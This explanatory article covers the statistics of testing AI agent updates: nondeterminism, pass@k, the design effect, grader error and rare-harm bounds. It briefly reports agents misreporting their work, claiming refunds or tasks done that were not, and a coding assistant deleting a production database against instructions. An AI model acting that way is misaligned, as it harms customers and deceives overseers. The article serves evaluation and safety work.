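# Deciding whether to release an AI agent update when repeated runs behave differently

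## Why one successful test run does not settle a release

An AI agent consists of a language model, its prompt, the tools it uses to act over several steps, and the code that controls those steps. A customer-service agent, for example, reads a complaint, looks up the order in a database, and then issues a refund or hands the case to a person. A run is one complete attempt by the agent at one task, and a trajectory is the full record of a run, including its messages, tool calls and tool results. Organisations change their agents often, and each time they must judge whether the new version is fit to replace the old one.

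Engineers who release conventional software rely on tests that give the same result every time, but an agent may behave differently when it repeats a task. It may check an account in one run and escalate the case in the next. One passed test therefore shows that the agent can pass, but not how often it will.

### Updates and release gates

The version in use is the incumbent, and the version up for release is the candidate. They may differ in the model, the wording of the prompt, a tool or the controlling code. Changes also come from the model's provider, and some are easy to miss. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, an agent that moves to Claude Fable 5.2 but still declares the previous computer-use tool gets an error on almost every platform, which its operator will notice at once. But if a conversation moves from Fable 5.2 to another model, the interface drops the reasoning Fable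 5.2 produced, and the request still succeeds.

A release gate is a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding from test results whether to ship a candidate, hold it for more evidence or repair, or reject it. Fixing the rule beforehand matters more for agents than for ordinary software because an agent's results vary more between runs. A candidate that succeeds on a task half the time has a 97% chance of passing at least once in five tries, so a team that reruns failed tests until they pass can easily ship an unreliable one.

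In an invented example, a retailer's refund agent handles 200,000 sessions a month and succeeds in 90% of them, so about 20,000 fail. The retailer will tolerate a refund to the wrong account in at most 1 session in 10,000, or 20 a month. Each test run costs $0.50.

Suppose the retailer tests a candidate once, on one typical request, and it succeeds. A candidate as good as the incumbent would succeed 90% of the time, but a worse one might still succeed 70% of the time, so one success is weak evidence that the candidate is as good as the incumbent. It is even weaker evidence about wrong payments. A candidate that misdirects 1 refund in 1,000, ten times the limit, would have about a 90% chance of completing even 100 test runs without a wrong payment.

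### Where the variation comes from

The most familiar source is sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ the sum of exp(zⱼ / T) over all tokens j

Here z is the score and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the choice favours the top-scoring token. The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) applies this to a support agent with four possible next moves. At temperature 1, the agent looks up the order 63.7% of the time, escalates 20.2% of the time, asks for clarification 14.2% of the time and denies the request 1.9% of the time. At temperature 0.5, lookups rise to 86.9% and denials fall to about 0.1%. With the refund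 agent's traffic, that would still mean more than 150 denials a month.

An agent can behave differently between runs even at temperature 0, where the software skips the random draw and takes the top-scoring token. Many teams expect this setting to make an agent repeatable, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists regression suites among the practices that rest on this mistaken assumption. Runs can differ because computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in batches. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and the order in which the chip adds numbers depends on the batch size. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference in the last digit can change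 which one the software takes.

Horace He measured the effect in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). He asked an open model with 235 billion parameters the same question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When he used routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of the batch, all 1,000 responses were identical. These routines were slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, a batch of requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

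The remedy also worked in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), where a test that gave as many as 18 different outputs in 50 trials gave one in deterministic mode. But only organisations that host their own model can switch on such a mode. Customers of a commercial interface may not even control the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers' models, tells its users that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 silently ignores the setting.

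Even if the model were perfectly repeatable, an agent's runs could differ because its surroundings change. The order database may change between runs, a payment service may time out, or a search may return a different paragraph of the refund policy. The test machine can also affect the result. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six allotments of computing resources. Scores differed by 6 percentage points between the most and least generous allotments. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since used Anthropic's method to recalibrate the time, processor and memory limits of its tasks, and they report fewer timeouts and errors. If a team tests the candidate on a larger machine than the incumbent, it can easily mistake the effect of the extra resources for an improvement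 in the agent.

Agents also amplify small differences. In a chat, a different token often changes only the phrasing, but in an agent it may change which tool the agent calls. The tool then returns different information, and every later step builds on it. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how one mistake can affect later steps in long office tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 filled in a customer form incorrectly, so the accounting software created a person instead of the company the task called for. The agent then attached two invoices, a payment and a journal entry to the wrong record, read the balance on the screen and declared that part of the work complete. The check on the customer record was worth only 1 of the 33 points, but the mistake lost the agent 10.

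### How large the variation is

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports the most thorough measurement. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported fault in a real software project and automated tests check the fix. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the code that controls a model) and two temperature settings, then ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on every task, for a total of 60,000 runs and 1.88 million tool calls.

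The three models, all with openly available weights, were Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding; and Devstral-2, which has 123 billion parameters. All three are mid-sized compared with the leading systems of 2026, although Bjarnason and colleagues call Devstral-2 large. The two scaffolds were nano-agent, a minimal program the researchers wrote themselves, and R2E-Gym, which had been used to train DeepSWE-preview.

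Each pass through the 500 tasks produces one score, the kind developers usually publish. The table gives the average and standard deviation of ten such scores for each combination.

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
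| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. For example, Qwen3-32B on R2E-Gym scored anywhere from 21.4% to 26.4% with nothing changed. The standard deviation is a better guide to the margin of error, because the gap between best and worst tends to widen with more passes. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. At that level, the difference between two single passes by the same agent has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so a 2-point lead over the incumbent on one pass each is weak evidence that a candidate is better.

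Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread in any of the six combinations, and increased it in four. It also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points on one scaffold and 15 on the other, so tests at temperature 0 may not show how an agent will perform when deployed at a higher setting. Changing the scaffold had an even larger effect. Devstral-2 scored nearly 29 points higher on nano-agent than on R2E-Gym, which is reason enough to treat a scaffold change as a full update, even when the model stays the same.

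Bjarnason and colleagues also measured where two runs first diverge. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median was the fifth token at the recommended temperature and the 56th at temperature 0, so greedy decoding (temperature 0) delayed the split but did not prevent it. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to change how the web framework Django steps through pages of results. The runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first went straight to a single file and broke the program by putting its patch in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

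### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

An average score hides whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time or on different ones. Three measures bring this out. Take N tasks and m runs of each, and let c be the number of successful runs on a given task. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. Then:

- pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is the average of c / m over the N tasks.
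- pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is the average of 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k).
- pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, is the average of C(c, k) / C(m, k).

A task that the agent solves in 7 of 10 runs contributes 0.7 to pass@1. It contributes 1 to pass@5, because any five of the ten runs include a success. It contributes about 0.08 to pass^5, because all five runs succeed in 21 of the 252 possible sets of five.

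On R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% success rate on single attempts (pass@1), solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts (pass@5), and solved 15.5% all five times (pass^5). Five attempts therefore gave mixed results on 37.4% of tasks, or about 187 of the 500. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success on each attempt, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 below 1%. So the agent solves some tasks dependably and never solves others, and on more than a third the outcome of a single run is partly luck.

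The refund agent's 90% success rate could come from different patterns of failure. If every session had the same 90% chance of success, pass^5 would be 59%. If the agent always handled nine out of ten kinds of request correctly and always failed on the tenth, pass^5 would be 90%, and the retailer could send the tenth kind to a person. Pass@k suits work that someone can check and retry, such as a code patch. It is not useful for payments, because a correct second attempt does not recover money that the first attempt sent to the wrong person.

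### Newer models

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model ran 165 general-assistant tasks from the benchmark GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, five times each, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. The paper measures outcome consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the success rate on each task. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the measure covers only how consistently the runs had the same outcome.

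Outcome consistency stayed low across all the models. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways. Overall reliability, which also included robustness and the accuracy of the agents' stated confidence, improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose steadily. The τ-bench result rests on few tasks, but Shi and colleagues also found variation between runs on office workflows. When they gave four models three attempts at each workflow, the best attempt scored about 8 points higher than a single one.

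### Three kinds of failure

How much of this variation an organisation can accept depends on what goes wrong. Most of the refund agent's failures are ordinary task failures, in which it gives up, asks a needless question or rejects a valid claim. Staff can usually correct these. They are also common enough to measure cheaply, since 400 runs cost $200 and are enough to estimate a 10% failure rate with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points.

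A refund to the wrong account is a harmful action, meaning its damage matters even if it is rare. On τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation across the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the rest. But their severity scale counts a grave violation as only four times as bad as a minor one, and a retailer may well consider a misdirected payment much more than four times as bad as a small miscalculation. Testing can still check for a rate as low as the limit of 1 in 10,000, but it takes about 30,000 runs without a single wrong payment to support that limit.

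Counting failures in test runs is not enough to rule out catastrophic actions, which are too rare to turn up in a test or too grave to accept even once. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it. The refund agent's equivalent might be to pay out on every open order overnight. American aviation authorities aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. A billion test runs of the refund agent would cost $500 million, and the agent would take more than 400 years to handle as many live sessions. Protection against such actions has to come mainly from limits on what the agent can do. Hydari and Iqbal recommend checking each consequential action and its details before it takes effect. For the retailer, that could mean a payment tool with a fixed ceiling on total refunds per hour.

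## What a measured failure rate is worth: tasks, repeats and graders

About 30,000 clean test runs would support the refund agent's limit of 1 wrong payment in 10,000 sessions. This estimate assumes that the runs are independent draws from the sessions the agent will handle, and that the retailer would notice any wrong payment among them. A real test can easily violate both assumptions.

### The population behind the rate

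A failure rate refers to a population of tasks. The retailer cares about next month's 200,000 refund sessions, and its test tasks are useful only as far as they resemble those sessions. Suppose simple requests make up 90% of live sessions and fail 8% of the time, while disputed requests make up 10% and fail 28% of the time. The live failure rate is then 10%, but the team will measure 18% if disputed requests fill half its test set. The team can correct for this by weighting each kind of request according to its share of live sessions. Weighting can't account for requests that the test set leaves out, such as gift orders where the buyer and the recipient have different accounts.

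*New Report*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in February 2026, separates two measures that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in a test set, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider set of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider error bars because the choice of questions adds uncertainty, so a difference between two models can be statistically significant on a benchmark but not in general. A release decision depends on generalized accuracy because customers' requests will differ from those in the test set.

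### Variation between tasks and between runs

Suppose the test set has N tasks and the retailer runs each one m times. Let pᵢ be the agent's failure rate on task i, and p its average failure rate over the population. A run either fails or does not, so the variance of one outcome is p(1 − p), which splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = B + W

B is the variance between tasks, which is the variance of the pᵢ. W is the variance within tasks, which is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). For the refund agent, B + W = 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. This is all W if every session is equally likely to fail, and all B if the agent always fails on one kind of request in ten and never on the rest.

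The variance of the measured failure rate is then:

B / N + W / (N × m)

Repeats reduce only the second term. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, point out that this term does not change when the total number of runs is fixed, so the best plan is to use as many tasks as possible. In their example, where B is five times W, spreading 400 runs over 100 tasks instead of 10 makes the standard error (the standard deviation of the estimate) 68% smaller.

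Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates how much repeats reduce the variance of the average score when a model's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Running each question twice cuts the variance by a third, running it four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

But new tasks cost money to prepare. If preparing a task costs C and a run costs c, the variance for a given budget is lowest when the number of runs per task is m = √((C / c) × (W / B)). If the retailer pays $20 to prepare each task and $0.50 for each run, and B equals W, the best number is about six runs per task. If it can draw tasks from recorded sessions at almost no cost, it should run each one once, though it would still need some repeats to measure consistency, for example with pass^k.

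Lowering the temperature does not replace repeated runs. Miller considers a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature 0, each chance becomes either 0 or 1. The variance within questions disappears, but the variance between questions triples, and repeated runs cannot reduce it.

### The design effect

The same split shows how many independent runs a set of repeated runs is worth. Let ρ = B / (B + W), which is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs of the same task. Then B = ρp(1 − p) and W = (1 − ρ)p(1 − p), and the variance of the measured rate becomes:

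[p(1 − p) / (N × m)] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first bracket is the variance that N × m independent runs would give. The second is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) credits to Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

With 300 tasks, 100 runs of each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so the 30,000 runs give about as much information as 594 independent ones. Further repeats would add almost nothing, because the effective sample size cannot exceed N / ρ, which here is 600.

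| Runs of each of 300 tasks | Total runs | Cost | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | $150 | 300 |
| 2 | 600 | $300 | 400 |
| 5 | 1,500 | $750 | 500 |
| 10 | 3,000 | $1,500 | 545 |
| 100 | 30,000 | $15,000 | 594 |

For a rare harm, the loss can be dangerous. Suppose that in 1% of sessions two customers' accounts are easy to confuse, and that the agent then pays the wrong one half the time. Its overall rate of wrong payments is 1 in 200, fifty times the limit, and the correlation ρ is about 0.5. A random set of 300 tasks still has a 5% chance of containing no such session, in which case all 30,000 runs will probably show no wrong payments. The retailer cannot rule this out by measuring the correlation, because ρ for wrong payments may differ from ρ for ordinary failures, and a test with no wrong payments gives no estimate of it. Running 30,000 different sessions once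 each is safer.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Mustahsan and colleagues ran most of their agents 64 times per question and found correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents. On GAIA's hardest questions, the correlation was 0.30 for GPT-4o with search and 0.63 for GPT-5. Mustahsan and colleagues interpret a higher correlation as a sign of a more dependable agent, but it also means that each repeat adds less information.

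Their recommended formula for the standard error nevertheless divides by the total number of runs, as if they were all independent. At a 10% failure rate, it would give 0.17 percentage points for the 30,000 runs above, when the real figure is 1.2 points. Miller fixes this by averaging each task's runs first and then calculating the standard error from the N averages.

Tasks can also be related to one another. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller allowed for this grouping, the standard error tripled, so the questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The retailer would have the same problem if it wrote ten variations on each of 30 orders and counted them as 300 tasks. The usual correction for grouped data also understates the error when there are few groups, and *GYROval* gives about 50 as the customary minimum.

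### Error bars and hierarchical models

The simplest error bar is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It fails badly on small samples. For example, after 50 runs without a failure, it has zero width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this method for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. For grouped questions, it recommends a Bayesian model that accounts for the groups.

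Hierarchical models do this by estimating how much tasks differ as well as the average. In the simplest version, the log-odds of failure on task i are a + uᵢ, where a is the overall level and uᵢ is the task's deviation from it, drawn from a normal distribution whose spread the model estimates. An analyst can add levels for kinds of request or versions of the agent. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents the UK AI Security Institute's framework for fitting such models. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares them with the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to changes in the available data.

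NIST's guidance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), also favours hierarchical models. In tests on 22 AI models, hierarchical models often gave narrower error bars than simple averages, but they required extra assumptions. They also helped to show where more testing would be useful. The AI models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Results on the table problems varied more from question to question, while results on the logic problems varied more between attempts at the same question. An evaluator would therefore learn more by adding new table problems and repeating the existing logic problems. A hierarchical model is less helpful for wrong payments, because the data contain no cases and its estimate therefore depends heavily on the analyst's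 assumptions.

Official advice on testing agents is still incomplete. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in January 2026 that covers agents as well as models. *Best Practice* (2026), from NAAIMES, a network of ten members including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, leaves agent evaluations out of its formal scope but notes that many of its practices apply to them. It recommends running several trials per item and using a power analysis to work out how many items a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. It also recommends adjusting prompts on one set of items and keeping another, typically 20–30% of the total, for the final measurement. A team that tunes its agent on the same tasks it reports results on will understate the failure rate.

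### False alarms

A grader is the program, model or person that labels a run as acceptable or not. Its sensitivity is the share of bad runs it flags, and its specificity is the share of good runs it passes. Suppose the refund agent's true rate of wrong payments is 1 in 10,000, and the grader catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of good runs. In 30,000 runs, the agent will make about 3 wrong payments, and the grader will flag nearly all of them, along with about 30 good runs. The retailer will see about 33 flags, or 11 in 10,000, and may reject a candidate that meets its limit.

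If the retailer knows the grader's error rates, it can correct the result. Let θ be the true rate, f the share of runs flagged, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. Flags come from bad runs that the grader catches and good runs that it flags by mistake:

f = sθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ)

Solving for the true rate gives:

θ = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders. It works well for common failures. If a grader catches 90% of ordinary failures and wrongly flags 5% of good runs, it will flag 13.5% of runs from an agent that fails 10% of the time, and the formula recovers the 10%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when s + c is close to 1, because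 the grader's flags then carry little information.

The correction is far less useful for rare harms. Suppose people have labelled m₀ good runs and m₁ bad ones to measure the grader's error rates, and the grader has labelled n test runs. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as:

[f(1 − f) / n + (1 − θ)² c(1 − c) / m₀ + θ² s(1 − s) / m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

With 30,000 graded runs and 1,000 good runs labelled by people, the standard error is about 11 in 10,000, while the rate being estimated is 1 in 10,000. Even if the retailer knew the grader's error rates exactly, the standard error would be about 2 in 10,000, because the number of false flags varies by chance.

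A second check on the flagged runs solves most of this problem with little work. A person can read 33 trajectories in an afternoon, or a program can compare each payment with the account used to pay for the order. If the second check is accurate, it removes the 30 false flags and leaves only the runs with wrong payments.

### Missed cases

Rechecking flagged runs cannot find the wrong payments that the grader missed. If the grader catches every wrong payment, 30,000 runs with no confirmed case support an upper bound (the highest rate still compatible with the results at 95% confidence) of about 1 in 10,000. The bound rises to about 1.1 in 10,000 if the grader catches 90% of them, and to 5 in 10,000 if it catches only 20%. If nobody has measured what share the grader catches, zero flags give no bound.

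*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a case of this kind at a company whose agent takes food and drink orders. The automated gate passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but human review of them found 23 distinct defects. The correction formula cannot help here, because it gives an estimate of zero or less when the gate flags nothing.

The grading model's notes had often described the problems. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it flagged suspected faults in 125, and 114 of those notes described trouble with the order confirmation or the shopping cart. But its scoring form had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate didn't use those scores and blocked only crashes, missing replies and violations of a few fixed rules. The study covers one company and simulated conversations that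 overrepresent difficult cases, so its rates may not carry over to other agents. But any team can fail to connect its grader's scores to its gate, and can catch the mistake by testing the gate on a run known to be bad.

Human annotators also miss defects. When two annotators independently labelled 80 of the company's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. Both found defects in the same 8 conversations.

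Sensitivity to a rare harm is hard to measure because a random sample contains so few examples. In a labelled sample with two defects, for example, missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points (Jarmak, 2026, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*). The retailer's problem is worse because 1,000 random sessions would probably contain no wrong payments.

One way to test a grader is to plant faults in good runs, as Mohammadi (2026) did with a simulated support desk in *trajectory-judge*. A model grader given only the customer's request and the agent's final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of runs with four types of planted fault. But none of those faults changed the reply, so the grader received the same text for the clean versions and flagged them equally often. Its apparent detection rate was therefore just its false-alarm rate. When Mohammadi told the same model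 to check each step, it caught every fault of those four types and flagged none of 100 clean runs.

A grader that raises no false flags in 100 runs has a record compatible with a false-flag rate of up to 3.6%, which would produce more than 1,000 false flags in 30,000 runs. Tests with planted faults also measure only how well a grader catches the mistakes that testers thought to plant.

### How often graders are wrong about agents

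Model graders make errors far more often than the 0.1% in the refund example. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 of them with expert labels on 1,302 web-agent trajectories. When the most precise grader judged a run successful, it was right 70% of the time. Unintended side effects were much rarer, and when a grader based on GPT-4o mini flagged one, it was right only about 7% of the time. When fixed rules passed a run, they were right 84% of the time, but they passed only 56% of the real successes, because an agent can complete a web task in ways that the rule's author did not foresee.

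Results with newer models are better. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, tested 30 combinations of model and grading method on 931 trajectories from phone agents. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%, while pairs of human annotators agreed 88% of the time before discussing their differences. On the hardest cases, one grading model tended to reject successes and another tended to accept failures. A team that changes its grader between testing the incumbent and testing the candidate may therefore see a difference that comes from the graders, not the agents.

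Graders can also do well at catching violations but raise many false alarms. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment. Its grader caught all 36 violations that an expert found in a sample of runs that had already failed a mechanical check. But its estimated specificity on such runs was 90.5%, meaning it wrongly flagged about 9.5% of those without violations. If a grader wrongly flagged good refund runs at the same rate, the retailer would have to find three wrong payments among about 2,850 false alarms.

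For a refund agent, the most relevant errors are actions it reports but never carried out. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 customer-service trajectories from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In 616 of the 1,730 failed runs, the agent claimed to have finished something it had not done, such as refunding $686 to a customer's card. Advani tested how well five grading models, given several kinds of instructions, could tell these runs from real successes, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Confident closing messages misled the graders, and none scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification.

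A simple classifier trained on word frequencies reached 0.83. But τ²-bench had identified the failures by comparing the final state of the database with the state the task required. A retailer that controls its test system can make the same comparison after every run, without relying on what the agent wrote.

Where the retailer does need a model grader, it should measure the grader's errors again for each candidate. A new version of the agent may fail in unfamiliar ways or write more persuasive messages, and *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a grader's error rates cannot in general be carried over from one agent to another. The paper recommends checking a random sample of each agent's runs, although its full procedure has not yet been tested on real agents with live graders. For the refund agent, that sample should include runs that the grader passed. If a person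 reads 300 of those and finds no failures, the failure rate among all the runs the grader passed is probably below 1%. That estimate is precise enough for ordinary failures, but enforcing a limit of 1 wrong payment in 10,000 still requires checking the payment records of every run.

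## How many runs it takes to bound a rare harmful action

The figure of 30,000 clean runs comes from a short calculation. Suppose the refund agent pays the wrong account with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs contain no wrong payment is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean test becomes, so after a clean test the retailer can rule out every p that would have given one less than 5% of the time. The upper bound is the p at which the chance is exactly 5%:

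(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Solving for n gives the number of clean runs that supports a limit of p:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 1 in 10,000, that is −2.9957 ÷ −0.000100005, or 29,956 runs. At $0.50 each, they cost about $15,000.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, and ln 0.05 is almost −3. The bound after n clean runs is therefore about 3/n, known as the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularized it in a 1983 medical paper, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave the rule for samples of more than 30 and urged surgeons to remember it when reading about an operation with no complications so far. For smaller samples, Browne proposed 3/(n + 1.7) in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*. This formula is within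 about 1% of the exact answer even for three or four cases.

Clean tests of ordinary size support only weak claims about rare harm. After 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, so the refund agent could still be sending about 2,000 refunds a month to the wrong account, a hundred times what the retailer will tolerate. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) recommends 50 reruns with no failures for each high-risk scenario, such as one involving personal data. Fifty clean runs give a bound of 5.8%, and an agent that fails 1% of the time would pass the test 60% of the time.

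Public safety tests of language models have the same problem. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the example of AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 harmful prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of giving none across 520 prompts, and at a rate of 1 in 10,000 the chance is 95%. Kaur wants developers who see no harmful output to also publish the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers, which is about 1 in 174 for 520 clean prompts.

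The 5% is a choice, and it affects how many runs are needed. The refund test needs about 23,000 clean runs at 90% confidence and about 46,000 at 99%. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control policies trained by trial and error, needs only 45 clean episodes because it uses 90% confidence and a 5% limit on the failure rate.

The bound also applies to one session at a time, and someone who wants to cheat the agent can keep trying. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what a clean record implies about repeated attempts at a task with several steps. In its example, an agent has failed ten test attempts at each of the four steps in a dangerous task. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, its chance of completing the task stays at or below 1% for at least 169 attempts at single steps, with 97.5% confidence. If the agent keeps its progress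 after a failure, the same record supports that limit for only 10 attempts. A fraudster who can resume a half-finished change of bank details would therefore have a better chance than one who has to start over.

### Bounds when some runs fail

A test with a few failures can still support a limit if it is long enough. If the retailer sees k wrong payments in n runs, the upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer would occur 5% of the time:

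sum over i from 0 to k of C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

This is the one-sided form of the Clopper–Pearson interval. It is exact because it uses the binomial distribution directly instead of a normal approximation. When k = 0, it reduces to the zero-failure formula. The table gives the number of runs needed to support each limit.

| Limit | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
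| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 474,385 | 629,578 |

Cutting the limit to a tenth requires ten times as many runs. For the refund agent, a test that allows one wrong payment costs about $23,700, and a test that allows two costs about $31,500. These figures are minimums, because correlated runs and harmful actions that the grader misses both increase the number of runs needed.

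### Safe agents that fail the test

The zero-failure test also blocks many safe agents. An agent whose true rate is half the limit, or 10 wrong refunds a month, has only a 22% chance of completing 29,956 runs without a wrong refund. An agent at a tenth of the limit has a 74% chance, so the retailer would still block about one in four of these safe releases.

A longer test that allows some failures reduces this waste. Each test in the next table has a 5% chance of passing an agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit, so they all protect customers equally well at that rate.

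| Wrong payments allowed | Runs | Cost | Passes at half the limit | Passes at a fifth | Passes at a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | $15,000 | 22% | 55% | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | $23,700 | 31% | 75% | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | $31,500 | 39% | 87% | 97% |
| 5 | 105,100 | $52,600 | 57% | 98% | over 99% |
| 12 | 194,400 | $97,200 | 82% | over 99% | over 99% |

The right test depends on how safe the retailer expects the candidate to be. If it expects a failure rate of a tenth of the limit, a test that allows one failure costs $8,700 more than one that allows none, and cuts the chance of wrongly blocking the release from 26% to 8%. The extra cost is probably worthwhile if a blocked release means weeks of delay. If the retailer expects a failure rate of half the limit, it would have to test almost a month's worth of sessions to give the agent an 80% chance of passing. In that case, making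 the agent safer may well cost less than running such a large test.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli show that waiting for a few failures makes a test much better at detecting a bad system. They compare a good system with a bad one that fails ten times as often, and set the test to reject the good system 5% of the time. The test accepts the bad system about half the time if it ends at the first failure, but only about 2% of the time if it continues to the third.

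A single failure in a long test can be evidence in the agent's favour, although the zero-failure rule rejects any agent that fails once. An agent whose wrong-payment rate is half the limit has a 33% chance of making exactly one wrong payment in 30,000 runs, compared with 15% for an agent at the limit, which would usually make more.

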